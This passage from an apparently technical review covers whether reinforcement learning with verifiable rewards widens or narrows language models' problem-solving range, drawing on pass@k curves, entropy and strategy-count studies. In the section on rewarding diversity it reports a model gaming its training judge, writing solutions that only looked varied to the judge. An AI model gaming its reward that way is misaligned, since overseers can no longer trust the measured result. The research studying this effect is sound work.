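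Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which the base model could not have memorized because it was released after the model's training data cutoff. The models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon finds valid solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that DAPO's training problems, which all had whole-number answers, were too unlike Minerva's.

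There were too many traces for people to read, so a language model with 8 billion parameters judged them. It checked each trace several times, and Wen and colleagues report results for traces that passed at least once, most of the time and every time. They also checked some of its verdicts by hand. If the judge sometimes accepts invalid traces, that will mostly help the base model, which produces more of them. It is more worrying if the judge rejects valid traces, because the base model writes much shorter solutions. Wu and colleagues report that these average about 1,400 tokens on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 5,000 for DAPO-32B. A judge that requires completeness may fail a short trace for leaving out steps that a mathematician would fill in easily. Some of the gap between the models could then come from how fully they write out their working.

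Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If valid traces reach the right answer more often than invalid ones, GRPO with large groups gives valid traces a positive advantage on average and invalid ones a negative one. This condition closely resembles Barzilai and colleagues' condition for individual steps, and it fails in the same cases, when a bad habit happens to produce right answers. In Wen and colleagues' DAPO run, the share of correct answers with valid traces rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its traces were still flawed.

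The study by Wen and colleagues is the best reply to Yue and colleagues on their own terms, because it uses the same kind of test with a stricter definition of success. Its main evidence comes from one pair of models tested on 60 AIME problems. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Wen and colleagues also claim that training widens coverage in programming.

### Longer training, with gains and losses counted separately

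Another reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia introduced ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, and reported that it expands what a model can solve. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it using GRPO with several additions to keep it exploring, including skipping groups of answers that all got the same result and, as in DeepSeek's training, periodically replacing the reference copy used for the KL penalty. The training problems included logic puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection.

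Wu and colleagues, who proved that training cannot add to a model's exact support, retested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of the researchers, including Liu, had also worked on ProRL. On puzzles about colouring a 20-point graph, ProRL's first version solved 88% on the first attempt and all of them within eight attempts. The base model solved none on the first attempt and needed 4,096 attempts to reach 90%. On two other kinds of puzzle, ProRL also kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

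These were exceptions. On nine other tasks, both models eventually reached 100%, although in one dice task the base model needed 8,192 attempts to match what ProRL did in 32. On three more tasks, the base model ended up ahead. In a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% and the base model 40%.

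Answer format also affects the comparison. ProRL was trained on Reasoning Gym and had learned the format its checker accepts, while the base model often gave answers in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and converted such answers before grading. Without these corrections, a gain from learning the format would look like a gain in solving the puzzles.

A coverage curve shows only the total, so it can stay level while a model gains some problems and loses others. Wu and colleagues therefore counted gains (problems that only the trained model solved) and losses (problems that only the base model solved) separately, over thousands of problems in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual recall. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

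| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Gains as a share of problems the base model failed | Losses as a share of problems the base model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
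| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Every trained model lost more problems than it gained, partly because the base models had already solved most of the benchmark problems, which left much more to lose than to gain. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained a larger share of the problems their base models had missed than they lost of the problems their base models had solved. These two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the problems the base models missed are the hardest ones.

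Chance also affects the counts of gains and losses. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, then nearly half the time it will solve the problem in only one of two runs of 8,192 attempts. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but it can't explain 175 against 48.

Continued training reduced coverage in this study as well. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. Its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, coverage rose by one problem partway through training but ended one problem lower than it started.

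They also trained one base model on the same dataset in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but fine-tuning led by 66.9% to 55.2% with 256 attempts. Further training on mathematics therefore doesn't always reduce coverage.

### Problems chosen because base models fail them

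A benchmark can hardly show whether a trained model has learned something new if the base model can already solve almost every problem. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark to avoid this. They started with 53,682 high-school competition problems, kept self-contained ones with whole-number answers, and discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter distilled model solved within 16 attempts. From a random sample of the rest, they kept problems for which at least one of two much stronger models reproduced the stated answer. Finally, they ran various open models with up to 8 billion parameters on each problem, 1,024 times per model.

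This left 181 problems that at least one model had failed in all 1,024 attempts, and 41 that no base model had solved. They are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 on a ten-point scale, as estimated by GPT-5.

Each trained model had 1,024 attempts at each problem its own base model had failed. The two ProRL models solved 7.8% and 9.6% of 115 problems, and another 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, solved 5.2%. Skywork-OR1, which has 7 billion parameters, solved 21.2% of 99. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that it did better because its training encouraged exploration, but it also had a different, larger base model. Two models distilled from stronger teachers solved 58.9% and 66.4% of the problems their base models had failed.

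Some of these gains would occur without any training. A base model with a one-in-1,024 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and may well succeed in another 1,024 attempts. Because the benchmark contains only problems the base model failed, it includes some that the model failed by chance. The ProRL models solved only 9 and 11 problems, so the right comparison would be a second run of the base model. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the 21 problems Skywork-OR1 solved, and the distilled models' scores are much too high to be explained this way. The benchmark also can't show whether training made a model worse at problems the base model could solve, because it excludes them.

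Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that answer checkers make mistakes. Some read only the first boxed answer and miss a later correction, or reject a correct set of numbers because it is in a different order. Even after 1,024 attempts, a model may appear unable to solve a problem only because it didn't write the answer in a form the checker accepts.

### A curriculum with some help from a teacher

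*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest reported expansion. Since GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt fails, the method first has the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times, to find those it solves rarely or never. A stronger model then writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the first model is trained on the solutions with supervised fine-tuning. Next, the model is trained with GRPO on problems from a difficulty range chosen to include some it can solve. The cycle runs three times.

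Cai and colleagues tried curriculum training on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed 538 problems, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The curriculum models failed 350 problems overall, so they must have failed 38 that their base models had solved.

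But each cycle includes solutions from a teacher, so this isn't evidence that reward alone can widen coverage. Cai and colleagues compare the full method with the base model and with ordinary RLVR, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone. A few dozen examples are very little data for distillation, but they might be enough to change how a model lays out its work or how long it works on a problem.

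Some of the base scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, solves none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% of them within 256 attempts, although Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge AIME solutions. A restrictive length limit or an unsuitable prompt could cause this. If so, part of the improvement comes from recovering an ability that the models already had. For another model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR reached higher coverage than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

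### What a trained model's choices add

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same crossing in newer models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scored 19.8% and the base model 10.3%. The trained model still led by 4.6 points at 128 attempts, but at 256 the two were nearly level, at 61.4% and 61.6%. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter pair.

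Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training had produced the gain only by making the base model's most likely responses more dominant. If so, sampling differently from the base model should produce the same gain. They sampled responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which strongly favours likely responses. On MATH500, this raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. So training did more than amplify responses that were already likely. It could still have worked by amplifying correct responses, which the base model's probabilities don't identify.

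In another experiment, they combined the two models. The base model generated the response, but wherever the two models had different most likely next tokens, they used the trained model's token. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in first-attempt accuracy. At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, about six points more than either model alone, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A trained model's token choices can therefore be useful in ways that don't show up in its own coverage curve, perhaps because its responses have also become less varied.

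Few of those choices look like a new method. Zhang and colleagues examined successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times and found that about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Making the base model begin every response with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the accuracy gain. Inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule more than halved the base model's accuracy, so the word seems to help only when there is something worth rechecking.

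Pass@k measures whether a model reaches an accepted answer within k attempts, under a particular prompt and length limit, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A model may newly solve a problem because it has found another method, or because it makes fewer arithmetic slips, writes for longer or formats its answer properly. It may also switch methods on a problem it could already solve, which won't change its score. Researchers have to classify the solutions to identify the methods. To find out where a method came from, they also need to know the model's training history, which is why some train models on synthetic tasks.

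### From small open models to the frontier

Yue and colleagues tested open base models with at most 32 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses in models with up to 14 billion, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion. In the table of gains and losses, larger models lose a smaller share of the problems they could previously solve, about 1% at 14 billion parameters against more than 6% at 1.5 billion. Size may not explain this difference, because the models were trained differently and the benchmarks were easier for the larger ones. The 9-point deficit on Minerva occurred in an even larger model, with 32 billion parameters.

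Frontier models are also trained differently. Many of the runs in these studies lasted a few hundred steps and used problems with a single short answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger scale, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might lead to new abilities. A model that can run code and see the result gets information during an attempt that its base model did not have when answering in one go.

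The test is hard to repeat on frontier models because companies seldom release the base versions and sampling is expensive. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 20,000 GPU hours on models with no more than 8 billion parameters. A frontier model may spend hours on one attempt at a research problem, and a thousand attempts by its base model would cost far more than most outside researchers could afford. The crossing curves are good evidence about short runs of GRPO and similar algorithms on small models, but they don't establish a limit on what longer training can achieve with larger ones.

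## Counting distinct strategies, and training methods meant to widen them

Researchers need other measures to tell whether reward training narrows or widens a model's range of methods, because pass@k doesn't count them. Many use token entropy, which takes little compute to track during training but only measures variety in the next token. Others sort the model's solutions by method and count the groups.

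### Token entropy and its fall

Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If those tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A model that gives two tokens a probability of 50% each has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy is 0.33 at 90% and 10%, 0.06 at 99% and 1%, and zero when the model is certain of the next token. Researchers usually report the average over all the tokens in a model's responses.

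This average tends to fall fast under RLVR. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without adding anything to keep entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The accuracy R on test problems closely followed the curve

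$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.6, a fall in entropy from 0.6 to 0.1 would raise accuracy from 42% to 49%. Using up the remaining 0.1 would add only one point, because accuracy at zero entropy is b − a, or 50%. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward, with a ceiling that one can predict in advance.

The curve's predictions are better evidence than its good fit, which would mean little alone because both quantities change quickly and then level off. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted final accuracy with a typical error of half a point in mathematics and two points in programming. But the ceiling applies only to this kind of run. Cui and colleagues say that other models and training data show different patterns, and accuracy under their own modified training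 rose well above the level at which GRPO had stalled.

The modification is based on why entropy falls. Reinforcing an already likely token lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. In the 90–10 case, raising the likely token to 95% lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, and raising the unlikely token to 20% increases it to 0.50. The likely tokens usually earn the reward, so entropy keeps falling. A tiny fraction of tokens causes much of the fall, and one of the modified methods penalises changes to only those tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%. Adding a bonus for entropy didn't help. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy rise out of control, and one in between held entropy steady without improving accuracy.

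### What entropy and wording miss

Entropy has some connection with reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that it is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and where models check or correct themselves. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links a steeper fall in entropy to poorer calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is less reliable as an indication of whether it is right.

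But average entropy can be a poor guide to the number of methods. Suppose a model solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 in 200 tokens. The first token is equally likely to begin factoring or the quadratic formula, and the rest of the text is always the same for a given method. The entropy is 0.69 at the first token and zero at the rest, so the average is about 0.0035. A second model always uses the formula, but at 20 of its 200 tokens, two wordings are equally likely. Its average entropy is 0.069, twenty times as high, though it has only one method.

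Comparing the wording of finished solutions causes a similar problem. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation as an example. A measure of wording can count two solutions as diverse when both use the quadratic formula but one writes out √(25 − 24) and the other goes straight to (5 ± 1)/2. Factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, by contrast, is a real change of method.

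*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this failure in actual model outputs. In one case, two solutions used the discriminant but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method with similar notation. Word overlap and embedding distance (which compares numerical summaries of the texts' meaning) both gave the two discriminant solutions a larger difference than the pair that used different methods.

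Lee and colleagues identify two causes. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever the method, because they all restate the conditions and format the answer. Solutions with the same method can also differ in trivial ways. Light rewording, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, pushed same-method pairs further apart than pairs with different methods. They also tested three more measures, including the share of distinct equations. All five usually distinguished a set of solutions with one method from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two methods from three, or three from four.

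### Counting approaches with a judge

Lee and colleagues call the variety they want to measure approach-level diversity. Under their definition, two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- how the solution sets up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
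- the viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry or classical geometry without coordinates

To test whether people could apply this definition, Lee and colleagues took 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. Two of 17 annotators independently labelled each pair, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in both geometry and counting problems. Lee and colleagues settled the disputed pairs themselves.

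They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort solutions into groups by approach, with instructions to merge groups when in doubt. This judge agreed with the human labels on 68 of 80 pairs (85%). Only two of its 12 disagreements were among the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed, so the other ten must be among the 16 disputed pairs. The judge is reliable in clear cases, but it contradicted the final label in most borderline ones. Repeating the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge led to the same conclusions.

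Lee and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO for 100 steps and counted the distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to the same problem. The average number of approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.79 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Meanwhile, pass@32 on an olympiad benchmark rose from 60.3% to 64.4% for the smaller model and from 66.5% to 71.7% for the larger one.

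These results are compatible because pass@32 counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, whatever the method. Suppose a base model solves a problem by one method in 1% of its attempts and by a second method in another 1%. Its pass@32 is about 48%. If training eliminates one method but the model now solves the problem by the other in 10% of its attempts, pass@32 rises to about 97%. A rise in coverage is therefore poor evidence that a model has explored more strategies.

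The two measurements also used different problems. Lee and colleagues counted approaches on 150 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. To get enough correct solutions to compare, they chose only problems that the smaller base model solved in at least a quarter of its attempts. Their counts therefore don't cover how the trained models solved problems they couldn't solve before training.

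A lower count also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost an approach, because the approach may only have become rarer. An approach that accounts for 20% of a model's correct solutions has a 97% chance of appearing at least once among 16 of them, but one that accounts for 2% has only a 28% chance. The count doesn't show which approaches a model lost or whether it gained any. A model that replaced two old approaches with a new one would appear only to have lost one.

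The narrowing has a practical drawback. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told models which approach to use and compared equal-sized sets of solutions. Sets with more approaches gave better results when the final answer came from a majority vote or the best-scoring solution. Further tests suggest that variety helps mainly when the model can carry out the different approaches.

### Other strategy counts

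*ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by studying database queries. The model translates a question into SQL, the standard query language, and an attempt is correct if it returns the same result as a reference query. A program extracts each query's structure, so joining two tables counts as a different strategy from filtering through a nested query. This is more consistent than a judge, but it counts two queries with different structures as different strategies even where a person might see the same idea.

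Their main measure, U@k, is the expected number of unique correct strategies in k attempts. If c_s of n attempts are correct and use strategy s, then

$$\text{U@}k = \sum_s \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Each term in U@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts is correct and uses a given strategy. Suppose that, of eight attempts, four are correct with a join, one is correct with a nested query and three are wrong. Any four attempts must include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. U@4 is 69/70 for the join plus 1/2 for the nested query, or about 1.49. A model can raise U@k just by getting more attempts right, whereas Lee and colleagues always base their count on the same number of correct solutions.

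Retention is the share of the base model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces. Moussa and colleagues calculate it from 128 attempts per question, on questions where the base model had at least two correct strategies. Retention should be compared with a figure somewhat below 100%, because another 128 attempts by the base model would also miss some of its rarest strategies.

With ordinary GRPO and three other training methods, retention was only 34–39% on BIRD, which supplied the training questions, and 30–37% on Spider, another benchmark. The trained models sometimes settled on a strategy that the base model had rarely used, rather than its most common one. Reward can evidently make a rare strategy common while reducing the total number of strategies.

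Hu and colleagues compare models with people using cover@n, the share of known human methods that appear among a model's correct solutions in n attempts. They collected several written solutions to each of 20 AIME problems, merged those with the same core idea and matched the model's solutions to the resulting list by hand. A valid method that isn't on the list doesn't count, so cover@n can't detect a strategy that no human source contains.

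*DyJR* (2026) also used a judge to count strategies, across 16 solutions to each of 50 mathematics problems. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 2.6 in a 4-billion-parameter base model to 1.3 after GRPO. This is a steeper fall than Lee and colleagues found, but the count includes coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so some of the decline may be desirable.

### Rewarding diversity

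An obvious remedy is to reward a model for varied solutions, and Lee and colleagues tested two existing methods that do this. DQO rewards a group of attempts for having embeddings that are far apart. DIVER gives a correct attempt a bonus if its wording or its set of equations differs from the other attempts. The table shows pass@32 on the olympiad benchmark, in percent, and the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions.

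| Training | 3B model, pass@32 | 3B model, approaches | 7B model, pass@32 | 7B model, approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.3 | 2.30 | 66.5 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 64.4 | 1.79 | 71.7 | 1.76 |
| DQO (varied embeddings) | 63.9 | 1.85 | 66.2 | 1.51 |
| DIVER (varied wording) | 65.9 | 1.52 | 72.2 | 1.52 |
| DIVER (varied equations) | 66.7 | 1.88 | 71.1 | 1.57 |

No method preserved the base model's range of approaches, and on the larger model all three diversity rewards did worse than plain GRPO. DIVER maintained the kinds of variety it rewarded, but about 81% of its gain in varied wording between steps 25 and 100 came from differently worded solutions that used the same approach.

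Lee and colleagues then rewarded variety in approaches directly. During training, a judge based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, grouped the correct attempts by approach. Each attempt got a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts in its group. If eight correct attempts all use one approach, their bonuses add up to 2.8, but if they split evenly between two approaches, the total is 4. The bonus should therefore have encouraged the model to vary its approach.

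Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge. The training judge's count of approaches fell by 18%, from 2.03 to 1.66, while the count by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, fell by 38%, from 2.30 to 1.43. GPT-5.2 counted 1.79 approaches after plain GRPO, so by its count the model used fewer approaches when trained with the diversity bonus than without it.

GPT-5.2 found more approaches than the training judge in solutions from the base model and from the model trained with plain GRPO, but fewer after training with the bonus. Two other formulas for the bonus gave the same reversal. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was producing solutions that only looked different to the judge that rewarded them. They ran this comparison only on the 3-billion-parameter model, so a larger model or a better judge might behave differently.

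### Rewarding rare correct strategies

Hu and colleagues also use a judge during training, but they apply its output after GRPO has calculated each attempt's advantage. They divide that advantage by f^α, where f is the number of attempts in the group that use the same strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose six of eight attempts use the quadratic formula and two use factoring, and half the attempts with each method succeed. GRPO gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. With α = 1, the weighting reduces the advantage to +0.17 for a success with the formula and +0.5 for a success with factoring. This stops a method from having a larger total effect on training just because the model uses it more often.

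The formula also applies to failures. In the example, a failed attempt by factoring gets −0.5, while a failed attempt by the quadratic formula gets only −0.17. The formula protects a rare method that works, but may discourage one that usually fails at first and needs practice to succeed.

Hu and colleagues report better results than GRPO across mathematics, physics and medicine. On AIME, the average height of Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k curve up to 256 attempts was 30.2% before training, 27.3% after GRPO and 33.5% after their method. These gains don't show that the model used more strategies, because the models that exploited the judge in Lee and colleagues' experiment also had pass@32 scores about as high as GRPO's or slightly higher.

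The comparison with human methods is more direct evidence. In 32 attempts per problem, the trained model found more of the human methods than the starting model on four of the 20 AIME problems, and as many on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the starting model found two. But Hu and colleagues didn't compare this coverage (cover@32) with that of a model trained by plain GRPO. A more accurate model produces more correct solutions to match against the list of human methods, so higher accuracy alone could explain some of the gain.

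### Replaying varied solutions

A third group of methods reuses old solutions to stop the model from forgetting alternatives. *DyJR* stores successful attempts for up to eight steps and penalises the model when the probability it assigns them drifts from what it was when the model wrote them. Ordinary GRPO continues on fresh attempts. *DyJR* stores the most attempts in the first 20 steps, when the model's range of solutions is narrowing fastest.

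On the 50 problems with strategy counts, this method kept an average of 2.2 strategies, compared with 1.3 for GRPO and 2.6 for the base model. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 34.1%, compared with 29.8% for GRPO. A plain entropy bonus gave 29.7%, and such bonuses also failed in Cui and colleagues' experiments. The benefit seems to depend on preserving alternatives that have already succeeded, since increasing randomness in general doesn't provide it.

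EliteReplay, a method by Moussa and colleagues, collects solutions before training starts. For each of 1,000 questions, it builds an archive with one slot for each approach and query structure, and each slot holds one correct solution. It repeatedly prompts the base model to try an approach missing from the archive, with an existing solution as a starting point. This finds rare approaches that plain sampling would mostly miss. Training then combines GRPO with learning to reproduce archived solutions, which is given a weight of 5%.

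On BIRD, EliteReplay reached a pass@128 of 74.8%, almost the same as the 73.7% of MaxRL, the best competing method. But it produced 9.1 unique correct strategies per question in 128 attempts, compared with 6.2 for MaxRL. It retained 62% of the base model's strategies on BIRD and 60% on Spider, far more than any competitor.

The difference matters for ambiguous requests. "Employees of a department" may mean the current staff or everyone who has ever worked there, and a useful system should be able to produce both queries. Within 128 attempts, EliteReplay covered both readings of 27.0% of ambiguous questions, compared with 14.2% for the best competing method. The untrained base model covered both for 37.0%, so even training with EliteReplay reduced coverage by 10 percentage points.

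Moussa and colleagues trained only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and only on database queries. Its first-attempt accuracy on MATH500 also rose, from 28.3% to 35.5%, but they counted strategies only for queries. A separate language model proposed and labelled the approaches for the archive. EliteReplay is good evidence that training need not discard so many strategies. It doesn't show that training can add strategies the base model couldn't produce when asked, because the base model wrote every solution in the archive.

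### Reports of wider variety

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, report that variety increased during training. Their method treats the model's most common answer across 64 attempts at a problem as correct, so it needs no reference answers. Attempts that agree with this answer earn more reward if their embeddings differ from the others, and an entropy bonus encourages further variety. The method differs greatly from plain GRPO, so the result doesn't contradict the narrowing that other researchers found with GRPO.

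Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and then gave it 16 attempts at each. They had a language model judge whether pairs of correct solutions to the same problem used different approaches. The share of differing pairs rose from 11.1% in the base model to 14.3% partway through training and 22.2% at the end.

The samples contained only 25 pairs at the start, 45 in the middle and 51 at the end. The rates therefore amount to about three differing pairs at the start and eleven at the end, a difference that chance could easily produce. None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of pairs, so the rates may rest on even fewer, once pairs on which the judge contradicted itself were excluded. The model's accuracy on these problems also more than doubled, so the later pairs probably include problems that the base model couldn't solve,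 and these may allow more approaches. Zhou and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, change the learning rule instead of adding a reward for diversity. Their algorithm, ROVER, estimates the chance that each possible next token would lead to a correct answer if the model chose all later tokens at random. It then makes tokens with higher estimates more probable, so two promising branches can both remain probable. For an 8-billion-parameter model on three competition benchmarks, ROVER's average pass@256 was 16.8 points above that of the best of the usual algorithms, and ROVER also stayed ahead of the base model. The gain in distinct strategies was much smaller, with a judge finding 6.8% more on AIME 2024 than after GRPO.

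He and colleagues also present a problem on which ROVER found two strategies that appeared in neither 32 attempts by the base model nor 32 by the GRPO model. The task is to count the ways of filling a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The answer is 45. All three models counted the possible top rows, whose digits add up to 8. One of ROVER's extra strategies uses inclusion–exclusion to count the possible bottom rows, whose digits add up to 19. This is valid, though a strict judge might call it a variant of the same idea.

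The other extra strategy is wrong. It limits the top-left digit to 5 through 9, with nine possibilities for each, and multiplies five by nine to get 45. But the example grid in the problem statement has a 0 in the top left. That digit can be anything from 0 to 8, with nine possibilities for 0, eight for 1 and so on down to one for 8, which also add up to 45. The judge counted an invalid argument as a new strategy because its answer was correct.

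Even the valid strategy may not be new to the base model. If a model uses a method in 2% of its attempts, there is a 52% chance that a sample of 32 attempts won't include it.

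## Experiments on choosing among and combining taught skills

To find out what reinforcement learning adds, some researchers invent a task the model can't have seen before. They teach the model a fixed set of skills with supervised fine-tuning, then train it with RLVR. Because they know which skills they taught, they can tell whether RLVR made the model better at choosing among them or led it to combine them in ways the fine-tuning examples didn't show. The drawback is that the tasks are artificial and the models are usually small.

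### Two methods for the same arithmetic

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), a study led from Microsoft Research, uses arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 that wraps around like an 11-hour clock, so 10 + 3 is 2. Each problem also replaces the numbers with symbols in a random order, which the model has to decode.

In one problem, e10 stands for 7, e2 for 3, e8 for 10 and e5 for 4. The model has to start with e10, add e2, add e8 and multiply by e5, working modulo 11. The forward method takes the steps in order. 7 + 3 is 10, then 10 + 10 is 20, which reduces to 9, and 9 × 4 is 36, which reduces to 3, so the answer is e2.

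An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number. Suppose the steps are the same and the result is 3. The backward method undoes the steps, starting with the last. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. So the model computes 3 × 3 = 9, subtracts 10 to get −1, which is 10 modulo 11, and subtracts 3 to get 7. The forward method also works, but the model has to carry an unknown through every step and then solve 4x + 8 = 3 modulo 11.

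Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. One version was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and a third on both, with the method picked at random regardless of the problem. All three solved about 80% of new problems of the same length. The researchers then used GRPO to train them on problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on these longer problems, in percent. In "evaluation" problems, the model is given the starting number and must find the result.

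| Methods taught | Evaluation, before GRPO | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before GRPO | Inversion, after | All problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 | 50.8 |
| Both | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 | 95.7 |

The models fine-tuned on only one method levelled off near 60% and 50%, while the model fine-tuned on both passed 95%. Within about 40 training steps, it had learned to use the forward method for evaluation and the backward method for inversion. No example had taught it which method to use for which task, so reward taught it to choose, though both methods came from the fine-tuning.

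Reinforcement learning also made the model better at carrying out a method. The backward-only model had no other method to choose, yet its accuracy on inversion rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. This gain required training on harder problems. When the researchers instead ran GRPO on problems with two to five steps, both single-method models got slightly worse at the longer problems.

A lack of reward doesn't explain the plateaus. With 11 possible answers, guessing succeeds 9% of the time, and the forward-only model does hardly better on inversion, at 11%. Guessing alone would produce at least one success in 53% of groups of eight, so GRPO often had something to reinforce, although a lucky guess doesn't indicate which method would work.

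Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no new reasoning patterns. Their runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and came after up to 20 passes of training on solutions written to a fixed template, which probably left the models little variety to explore. Other studies had similar results, however. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, reports accuracy near zero after reinforcement learning in most settings that required an unfamiliar kind of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects and could combine the skills they had practised, but they still scored near zero on a different kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

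The arithmetic task also suggests that "wait" may have become more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero because the model was matching its method to the problem. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90% of the training problems evaluation problems, the forward method rose to about 90% of their model's outputs. That model was choosing the method that suited each problem, but someone who only counted outputs might conclude that training had amplified a habit it already favoured.

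### Nesting functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reward can teach a model to combine skills that it learned one at a time. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". If another then writes the string twice, the result is "tiheastiheas". A problem's level is the number of nested functions it contains.

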